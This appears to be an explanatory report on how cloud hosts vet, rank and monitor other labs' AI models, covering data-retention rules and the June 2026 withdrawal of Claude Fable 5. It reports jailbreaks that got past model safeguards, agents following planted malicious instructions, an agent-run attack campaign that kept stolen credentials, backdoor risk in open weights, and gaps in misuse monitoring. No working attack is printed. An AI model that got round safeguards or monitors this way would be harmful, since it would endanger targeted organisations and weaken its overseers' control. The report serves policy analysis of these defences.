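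Google Cloud's documentation has described scans to confirm that files from featured partners are authentic, and Google relies on Hugging Face's scanner for models from that library. These are also security checks. Oracle has only five suppliers, so it could test every model it sells, but it doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it does.

### What the hosts' frontier safety policies cover

In a frontier safety policy, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each have one, but these policies mainly cover models the companies develop themselves.

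Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, or do expert-level work on its own. Microsoft rates the risk from each ability as low, medium, high or critical. If it can't bring a high or critical risk down to medium, it promises to pause development and deployment. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. In February 2026, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, but it hasn't yet set risk levels for either.

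The framework says it "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". It also covers an outside model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing operations that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Ordinary customization takes far less than that, so Microsoft can list Grok or DeepSeek without triggering the framework. (It also applies to any model "in scope" of frontier AI laws, which would presumably bring in an outside model only if the law treated Microsoft as its developer.)

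Amazon's policy covers "frontier models developed by Amazon". It sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses one without suitable safeguards. Senior leaders decide whether to deploy. If Amazon's own Ergo crossed the cyberattack threshold, Amazon would have to hold it back until safeguards were in place, but the policy requires nothing if a Chinese open model on Bedrock crosses the same threshold.

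Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is likewise written for Google's own models, such as Gemini. Oracle doesn't appear to have a frontier safety policy, and it has no frontier model of its own.

The hosts therefore rely on the labs to test for the most dangerous abilities. xAI does this under its own policy, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation. Relying on the labs leaves the largest gap when a lab publishes no such tests. Neither Microsoft's framework nor Amazon's specifies who at the company may delay another lab's model, though both name the people who decide on the company's own models.

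Governments now test some models before release, but officials don't block releases. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported on May 5 that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let US officials evaluate new models early. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, leads the work, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute will test models too. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar arrangements under President Biden.

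The agreement seems to apply to the models a company makes, not the ones it hosts. Microsoft describes outside evaluators examining "our AI models and systems". Officials can test Grok early, whichever cloud sells it, because xAI signed. No Chinese lab was part of the agreement, so Microsoft's signature doesn't let officials test DeepSeek's next model early.

### Microsoft's safety ranking

In June 2025, Microsoft began ranking models in its catalog by safety. Liu (2025) explains in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* that the main ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of prompts designed to get a model to do something harmful. The prompts cover seven areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. A model's score is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, so lower is better. A model that complied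 with 30 of 300 harmful prompts would have a rate of 10 percent.

Customers can also see a chart that plots safety against quality, and separate rankings for detecting hate speech and for knowledge useful in making weapons. The weapons ranking is hard to interpret. A higher score means more dangerous knowledge, but a model that is good at biology in general will probably score higher too.

Liu acknowledges that no single public test covers every kind of safety, that many of the tests have become too easy, and that HarmBench covers a limited set of topics. Liu doesn't mention that labs can train their models to refuse HarmBench's prompts, because anyone can read them. Still, Microsoft runs the same test on many labs' models, which lets customers make comparisons that the labs' own reports usually don't allow.

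### DeepSeek R1 was listed within days

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Microsoft listed it on January 29, and Amazon offered it a day later. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025) reports that Nadella "moved with haste" to get engineers to test and deploy R1. The turnaround was unusually quick for Azure and became the new standard.

Microsoft said that R1 had gone through red teaming, safety evaluations, automated assessments of its behavior and security reviews, according to VPNCentral. Unless DeepSeek gave Microsoft early access, these checks took nine days at most. Amazon pointed customers to Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter that they set up themselves.

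CAISI published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. Using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models tested. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

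The most secure DeepSeek model CAISI tested was a later version of R1 than the one the hosts first listed, and CAISI's results don't show how well the hosts' filters would have worked. But a weakness this large should have been easy to find in nine days, since a basic jailbreak test can take just a few hours. Microsoft may well have found it and decided that its filters were enough, which is plausible given how it later treated Grok.

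### Microsoft delayed Grok 4 but kept selling Grok

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, days after its Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Microsoft had been preparing to launch the model on Azure. According to Warren, its red team tested Grok 4 throughout July, and a source described some of the early reports as "very ugly". Microsoft gave a handful of customers a private preview instead of opening the model to everyone. Warren's account relies on unnamed sources, and Microsoft wouldn't comment on the record.

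Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all customers in September. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* says that Microsoft and xAI had spent the past month working on "responsible design", and that the content filter would be on by default. Even after this work, the model card, Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), calls the model "less aligned" than the others Microsoft sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on Microsoft's safety and jailbreak tests. The delay gave Microsoft time to add protections and write this warning.

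Grok caused a much bigger scandal that winter. Starting in late December, users on X asked it to alter photos of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports estimates that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. X announced new restrictions on January 14, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

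None of the four hosts appears to have dropped Grok over the scandal. They had a reasonable argument for keeping it, since the Grok models at issue here produce text, while the abuse came from an image generator on X. But the scandal was evidence of how carefully xAI tests its products before release, and hosts rely on xAI's testing for the dangers they don't test for themselves.

Microsoft added Grok 4.20 in the spring of 2026, first as a preview and later as a full release. Microsoft's model card *grok-4-20-reasoning* describes it as "less safe" than the other models Microsoft sells directly, and *grok-4.3* describes the next version the same way. Both cards report much higher jailbreak success rates than for other models. They also require customers to use the content filter and safety instructions, whereas the 2025 card said only that customers "should" use them. Microsoft warns that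 these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

AWS began selling Grok on June 15, 2026, five months after X's restrictions. AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) recommends the model as "especially well suited" to work such as customer support and case law research. A buyer who read only that announcement could miss that Microsoft had tested the same model and found it easier to jailbreak than competing models.

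AWS later added Grok 4.6 to Bedrock, and on August 28 it extended the model to GovCloud, its cloud for US government work (AWS (2026) calls the lab SpaceXAI). The newest Grok model in AWS's catalog is now Grok 4.7.

Microsoft's card for its Grok 4.6 preview, *grok-4.6*, has no safety verdict and doesn't require any filter. Grok may have improved, Microsoft may not have finished its tests, or Microsoft may have stopped publishing the results on the card. Customers can't tell from the card which explanation is right, and each would call for a different level of caution.

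### Chinese models after the September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The agencies' advisory concerned how the companies trained their models, not how the models behave, and it did not ban them.

Amazon had been expanding its selection of Chinese models before then. In February, it added models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot to its Sydney region, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for the latest open-weight models in Asia Pacific* (2026). Its Bedrock list still includes five Chinese developers. Microsoft was selling DeepSeek's models directly in May 2026 and hasn't announced their removal. No host is publicly known to have dropped a Chinese model because of the advisory, though one could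 have removed individual versions without saying so.

Hosts run Chinese models in their own data centers, where the developer can't see the traffic. This addresses the common worry that customers' data could end up in China, but it doesn't remove the risk of a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft's red team has been working on ways to detect backdoors in open-weight models, but a clean scan can't prove that a model has none.

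Distillation could also be a safety problem, because a model trained to copy a stronger one's answers may pick up its skills without all of its safeguards. Hosts could check for this by running the same jailbreak tests on the Chinese model and the American model it allegedly copied.

### Does competition shorten the checks?

Hosts are under pressure to list models quickly. Herzog writes that AWS's customers regularly ask for the latest models "as quickly as possible after they're released". These are the gaps between a lab's release and a host's listing in four cases:

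| Model | Lab's release | Host's listing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | Microsoft, January 29, 2025 | 9 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Microsoft, May 19, 2025 | About 3 months |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Microsoft, September 2025 | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | AWS, August 18, 2026 | 6 days |

The listing date for Grok 3 comes from Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025), and the release date for Grok 4.6 comes from Classmethod's *I tried xAI's Grok 4.6, which became available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

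The gaps don't show how long anyone spent testing. Some of the time may have gone to contracts and engineering, and Microsoft seems to have timed Grok 3 for the first day of its developer conference. A host can also start testing before the public release. Microsoft was able to list most of OpenAI's new models on the day they came out because the two companies worked together in advance. AWS may also have had early access to Grok 4.6.

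Microsoft's conduct fits the idea that hosts hurry when demand is high. It rushed to list R1 while the model was making headlines around the world, but took its time with Grok 4 after a scandal made that model a risk to Microsoft's reputation. Waiting probably did it little harm, since it could sell OpenAI's models in the meantime. But two cases at one company are weak evidence, and Microsoft delayed Grok 4 even though Oracle had agreed in June 2025 to sell xAI's models.

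The hosts' own testing records would be better evidence. If each model card gave the dates when testing began and ended, outsiders could see whether hosts spend less time testing models that their competitors are about to list. OpenAI's models would make a useful comparison, because only Azure sold the leading ones before April 2026. Azure's right to release them first would complicate the comparison, because it takes some of the competitive pressure off Microsoft.

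Independent testers could also run the same jailbreak tests through each cloud on launch day and again a month later. If far fewer jailbreaks worked the second time and the model's weights hadn't changed, the host had probably launched the model before its filters were ready.

More time for testing would help only if hosts acted on the results. Microsoft found that Grok 4 was riskier than its other models, took weeks to add protections, and then sold it anyway. None of the hosts appears to have published a minimum safety score for listing another lab's model.

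## Who watches for misuse once a hosted model is in use?

On most clouds, the company that runs the model also watches for misuse, and that company is usually the host. AWS monitors traffic on Bedrock, Google monitors its own platform, and Microsoft monitors OpenAI's models in Foundry. The main exception is Claude in Foundry, which Anthropic runs and monitors itself. In June 2026, Anthropic demanded that its strongest models' traffic be stored for 30 days on every cloud. Customers objected, and by December the clouds and customers had taken over much of the monitoring.

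### What a single request can't show

A safety classifier can check each prompt and answer as it passes. This works for a request that is dangerous by itself, such as one for help building a weapon, but less well when each request looks harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system can connect the two only if it retains information from the first conversation.

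A thief may also use a bank's stolen key to send requests that look ordinary one at a time, so that only a change from the bank's usual pattern reveals the theft. AI agents make misuse harder to detect because they work over many steps. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organizations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

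A record of past requests can help a host tell attackers from ordinary customers. Suppose a classifier flags 1 in 100 of an ordinary customer's requests as mildly suspicious, and 2 in 100 of an attacker's. A single flag only doubles the odds that the sender is an attacker. Over 1,000 requests, the classifier would flag about 10 from the ordinary customer and about 20 from the attacker. An ordinary customer would reach 20 by chance only about one time in 300. But if a host with 30,000 ordinary customers listed everyone who reached 20, the list would still include about 100 innocent customers, and the host would probably have to look at their prompts to clear them.

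A company can count warnings without storing prompts. Anthropic has kept its classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention. But a company needs the text to tell innocent customers from attackers, or to find misuse when no single request set off a warning. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some information. The companies have disagreed mainly about how much it must retain and who should hold the record.

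### Why the clouds promised to keep labs out

Many customers wanted a barrier between their data and the companies that train models. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, AWS's promise that labs would never see prompts got Bedrock through customers' purchasing, legal and security reviews.

US health-privacy law generally requires a hospital to have a special contract with any company that handles patient records on its behalf. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had such a contract with AWS and used Bedrock for that reason, but had none with Anthropic. If Anthropic could read the prompts, the hospital would need a second contract before using the model for the same work.

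The barrier weakens safety because the lab, which knows most about the threats, can't see the evidence the host holds. A lab knows which of its model's abilities are dangerous, builds classifiers for them and sees attacks on the service it runs. The host knows who is paying and has the traffic, but it may be watching models from a dozen or more developers. If Anthropic discovers a new kind of attack among its direct customers, it can't search Bedrock's traffic for the same attack. It would have to ask AWS to look, and the two companies don't appear to have published a procedure for that.

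### Bedrock

AWS may run automated abuse detection on any model in Bedrock, but it stores more traffic for some models than for others. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps traffic that its classifiers flag for up to 30 days, so that automated systems can analyze it later. For Claude Fable, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS employees may read what the classifiers flag. AWS doesn't give the stored traffic to OpenAI or Anthropic.

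Customers control this through a setting that AWS's *Data retention* describes. It has four main modes, from the strictest to the most permissive:

- **none**: AWS stores no prompts or answers and shares nothing with the lab.
- **default**: The model's own policy applies. AWS may store text to prevent abuse, but the lab doesn't receive it.
- **aws_review**: AWS may store the text and have its own staff review it. The text stays within AWS.
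- **provider_data_share**: This was the permission to share text with the lab. AWS now marks it as legacy and shares nothing under it.

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June, customers could use it on Bedrock only in the sharing mode. AWS review has since replaced that requirement, and customers who had already agreed to sharing don't need to change anything. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, HKU SPACE's repost of the launch announcement, confirms that AWS had made the switch by the time it launched Fable 5.1 around the start of September.

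The mode sets the most retention and review that a customer will permit, and each model has its own minimum requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 needs no retention, so AWS keeps nothing from it even if the customer has agreed to review. Claude Fable 5.2 requires review, so a customer who has chosen "none" gets an error. An insurer could allow review in a project where its engineers use Fable and forbid it for the claims assistant that handles customers' medical details.

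When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the account to ask how the customer is using Bedrock. It can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't reply. If the customer is a software company with thousands of users of its own, AWS may see only one account, and the company would have to work out which user was responsible.

### Google Cloud

Google has one monitoring system for most models and a stricter one for the most capable. Under the ordinary system, Google Cloud runs automated classifiers and may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days. Authorized employees can read those prompts, contact the customer and, in serious cases, suspend the account.

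This ordinary logging covers only customers on Google Cloud's standard terms of service. Customers with a separate master agreement are exempt by default, and others can apply for an exemption. A master agreement is usually a negotiated contract, so the exempt group probably includes many of Google's biggest accounts. Google knows more about who those customers are, but someone could still steal their credentials.

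The stricter system closes that gap for a few models. Before anyone can use Claude Fable or Mythos, someone with authority to bind the organization must accept Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum. Google then keeps logs of every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, even if no classifier has flagged them, and searches the logs with automated tools. Customers may not be able to opt out.

In August, Google also required customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share this data with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* tells customers that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. The data could be shared without leaving that cloud if Anthropic's systems read it there. It isn't clear whether Google still requires sharing from customers who haven't joined Anthropic's newer program, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

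### Foundry and Oracle

Microsoft's own filters and reviewers watch OpenAI's models in Foundry, while Anthropic runs both the service and the monitoring for Claude.

A Foundry customer sets retention for a whole Azure subscription, the account under which Microsoft groups and bills services. A bank that has zero retention for older Claude models therefore has to create a separate subscription to use Fable under the 30-day rule. This takes more effort than changing the setting for one Bedrock project, but it keeps zero retention for the bank's other Claude traffic.

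Oracle promises zero data retention for xAI's Grok models, so nobody can review past Grok traffic there for patterns of misuse. xAI manages the models and could still check each request as it arrives. Microsoft found in tests that several versions of Grok were easier to jailbreak than the other models it sells, which makes the lack of a record on Oracle more concerning.

This is how the standard arrangements compare for customers without a special exemption:

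| Model and cloud | What the watcher may store | Who watches | Does the lab see the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | No |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | No |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google | Google required sharing for Fable 5 in August |
| OpenAI's models in Foundry | A sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft | No |
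| Claude Fable in Foundry | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Yes, approved reviewers can read flagged content |
| Grok on Oracle | Nothing | Live checks only, if any | Not after the answer is sent |

### Anthropic's June rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and made both Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and would create a higher risk if misused. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for them on every platform. It added version 5.1 of both models on August 31 and version 5.2 on November 9. Its other models stayed under the old terms.

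Anthropic gave two kinds of attack as reasons for the rule. In one, an attacker sends hundreds of variations of the same prompt, hoping one will get through. The other is a spying or extortion campaign that can be seen only by looking across many requests. Anthropic allows only a small set of approved people to read the flagged conversations it stores, and it records each time they do in a log they can't alter.

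Customers complained most loudly about Bedrock. AWS told them that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", but Anthropic wrote on its support page that the data would stay in AWS. Analysts at Securosis, who argued that AWS had given up Bedrock's neutrality, suggested that Anthropic might be reading data stored inside AWS. Even then, Anthropic would be one more company with access to customers' prompts. European customers would have to revise their privacy contracts and check the legal basis for each use. A German practitioner called the change "a deal breaker for us" in a Reddit comment that InfoQ quoted.

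AWS also gave no warning. The command that turned on sharing for an entire account became available with the models, before customers' security teams knew it existed. A US export order took both models off the market three days later, and they returned in July with the retention rule still in place.

Clearer instructions could have fixed the lack of notice, but the loss of neutrality was harder to fix. Anthropic had a good argument that someone must store the data for a while, but that doesn't mean the lab has to read it. AWS could store and review the data itself, as it now does. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic also didn't explain why it chose 30 days.

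Anthropic said in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its commercial success, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

### OpenAI's alternative

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems would look for patterns across a customer's requests, but OpenAI's employees would never see the text.

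*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, explains how misuse monitoring works for customers with zero data retention. When a classifier flags an exchange for further checks, or random sampling selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. They must stay there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of these records, but if the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI can't decrypt them with its key alone.

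If the automated system finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity and can decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it using its own records. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share the text in an appeal. For example, a security company might show that a supposed attack was a test its client had paid for.

"Zero retention" therefore means that OpenAI doesn't keep the text, even though the customer may have to. OpenAI's API terms also allow it to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for a particular model after giving written notice. It can then store the text in encrypted form without human review or, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, let employees read flagged content. Zero retention doesn't cover images that may show child sexual abuse for any customer, because US law requires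 companies to report such material.

At first, nobody outside OpenAI could check the main claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details wouldn't be public until September. OpenAI began introducing the system to API customers on September 22 and has since published a technical paper. Gogia had no doubt that the design could work, but he expected verification to be difficult. It is easier for a customer to confirm that the records are in its own storage than to confirm what OpenAI's software does while reading them.

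### Anthropic changes its design

On September 1, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of offensive hacking, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. These systems warn the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

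Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. These companies generally accepted the case for monitoring but objected to an outside reviewer, because many of them must by law limit who sees confidential client files or drug safety reports. Their own staff already have permission to read such material.

Competition probably sped up the change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to list its shares. But designing a system with 100 customers takes longer than two weeks, so Anthropic must have been working on it before OpenAI's preview. Under pressure from customers, Anthropic changed who holds the data and who reads it, but it didn't give up long-term monitoring, and the new design keeps the ability to look across many requests.

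Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible companies use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work. On Bedrock, this exemption runs through December 31, 2026. Classifiers still check these companies' requests as they arrive, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. But for up to four months, some large companies have been able to use Fable without the monitoring that Anthropic had called essential. That was a real concession, even if vetted banks are less likely than most customers to misuse a model deliberately.

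Bonifacic (2026) reported the launch on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. As of early December, the system is in public beta for eligible organizations on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Anthropic says support for Foundry is coming soon. Customers who don't join or don't qualify remain under the 30-day rule unless they have the temporary exemption.

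The beta also changed who carries out the monitoring that Anthropic decided these models need. In September, Wells Fargo's security chief praised an arrangement in which the bank held the data "while Anthropic operates the detection". That arrangement still applies when a customer buys directly from Anthropic. But Pogorelec reports that AWS operates the safeguards on Bedrock and Google operates them for the version of Claude it manages, with all the data staying inside their clouds.

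### What each design lets the companies do

The two designs are now much closer than they were in August, but they differ in what the lab learns:

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the customer stores | Prompts and answers | Exchanges picked by a classifier or by sampling |
| How long | Anthropic hasn't given the length of the window | 30 days |
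| Who runs the detection | Anthropic, AWS or Google, depending on where the customer buys | OpenAI |
| What the lab's employees see | No prompts or answers | The category and severity of an alert |
| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers | The full alert |
| Where it works | Anthropic's platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud | OpenAI's own API |

In both designs, the customer has to investigate. A bank's security team can load Anthropic's Safety Cases into the software it already uses to track threats, then look up the conversations in its own storage. This works well when someone steals a key, because the customer is the victim and can cancel the key at once. It also works well when an agent has broken into a database its user never meant it to touch.

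Both monitoring systems are weaker when the customer misuses the model or ignores warnings. OpenAI's employees can see an alert's category and severity, so they can suspend the account without reading the text. Anthropic says its warnings go directly to customers, but it doesn't appear to have explained what it learns about an alert on Bedrock or what happens if a customer does nothing. Both systems are limited to approved business customers, which should make deliberate misuse less common.

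Anthropic originally argued that it had to compare activity across accounts as well as over time. It is also unclear whether anyone can still compare activity across customers, because each customer's logs may now be in separate storage under separate keys, and three companies may be running the detection. The companies could share the signs of a new attack without sharing anyone's prompts, as security companies often do, but none of them has described such an arrangement for Claude.

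Hosts have gained a larger role in safety and a small new source of income. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and retrieving the logs. AWS also knows a customer's billing history and whether someone has just logged in to the account from an unusual place, which Anthropic doesn't. It might use this information to spot a stolen key sooner than Anthropic could. But AWS also sells OpenAI's models and many others, so it has to understand each one's dangers well enough to know what to look for.

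### Open-weight models

When an insurer runs an open-weight model itself on rented machines, neither the lab nor the cloud company reads the prompts by default, so the insurer is the only company in a position to notice misuse.

A host can still monitor an open model that it runs as a service. AWS's general abuse detection covers all of Bedrock, including open models. AWS also stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's models for 30 days, but this rule exempts four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI may see little point in requiring logs for a model that anyone can download and run without them. The open models are also less capable than GPT-6 Astra, so each misuse is probably less risky.

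This difference will matter more as open models improve. Amazon's Ergo has already outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon's own business tasks. If a future open model reaches the level of capability that led Anthropic to require 30 days of logs, customers will be able to run it without any logs.

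## What did the June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show about a host's power?

On June 11, 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the US Treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. By the next night nobody could use the model on any cloud, and it stayed offline for almost three weeks. The Commerce Department caused the shutdown through an order to Anthropic. Amazon could have stopped selling Fable 5 on Bedrock, but it had no authority to shut the model down elsewhere. Its part was to find the flaw and report it to officials who already distrusted Anthropic.

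### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. AWS sold Fable from the first day through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs (AWS, 2026).

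The government knew the launch was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US and British officials were among those who tested Fable's safeguards beforehand, for thousands of hours in total. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company gave notice of the release several times and officials didn't object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). But an executive order of June 2 had just called for a voluntary security review of new frontier models. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* points out that Anthropic welcomed the order and then released Fable before the review process existed, which probably annoyed the administration.

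That week, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday, June 11, Jassy mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks threaten banks. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. According to Axios, Amazon called officials that night to share a report on the jailbreak. At least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

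On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 1 p.m. in Washington, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not comply, and the export order arrived at 5:21 p.m. At 9:26 p.m. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). Users had lost access to the model by about 10 p.m.

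Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday, but the talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected partners. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30.

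Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes using the model on Bedrock the same day. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry customers regained access soon after Anthropic's relaunch.

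### Who gave the order and who carried it out

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Raised concerns with officials | Amazon and, reportedly, at least five other companies |
| Issued the order | The Commerce Department, over Lutnick's signature |
| Had to comply | Anthropic |
| Extended the cutoff from foreign nationals to all users | Anthropic |
| Removed the models from Bedrock | AWS, at Anthropic's request |
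| Removed the models from Anthropic's own services | Anthropic |

The order covered only foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. A host would have struggled with this too. AWS, for example, knows which company pays for an account, but usually not the nationality of each employee who sends a prompt.

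In his letter, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply, but only AWS could switch off the copies of Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock. AWS posted its notice about four hours after the letter arrived. If AWS had waited until Monday, Anthropic might have faced penalties for a service it didn't operate.

Companies that had built products on Fable also had to respond to the withdrawal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check whether any supplier could still send requests to a suspended model, and to record when they cut off access and what they used instead.

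### Remote access as an export

Commerce used an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new steps in this letter. First, if the controlled item is the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, Commerce had never before treated a model as controlled technology. Second, Commerce counted remote use of the model through an API as an export, although a foreign user receives only the model's answers, not the model.

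The department's export bureau had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers don't think the bureau has that power yet.

The order's scope was also unusual. It required a license for every foreign person, although one of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

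Anthropic complied without waiting for a court, so the order took full effect despite its doubtful legality. The reasoning behind it could also apply to the hosts. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI-driven cloud products, especially security tools, could face the same treatment, and a future letter might go directly to AWS.

### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

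Anthropic also argues that Amazon's technique never unlocked the abilities that the company's safeguards are meant to restrict. Anthropic sets its safety classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and says the technique only got requests within that margin through.

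Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and agreed. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents and that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask. But Anthropic had chosen her to review the report, and Amazon doesn't appear to have published it, so outsiders can't easily check either side's description.

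Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because none of them reached Mythos's level. Anthropic's comparison shows that what Amazon got out of Fable was available elsewhere, but it doesn't fully answer this concern. Fable contains the same model as Mythos, so the officials may have worried about what someone else could get out of it. Anthropic's best reply is that, despite all that testing, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. That is reassuring, but Anthropic expects somebody to find one eventually.

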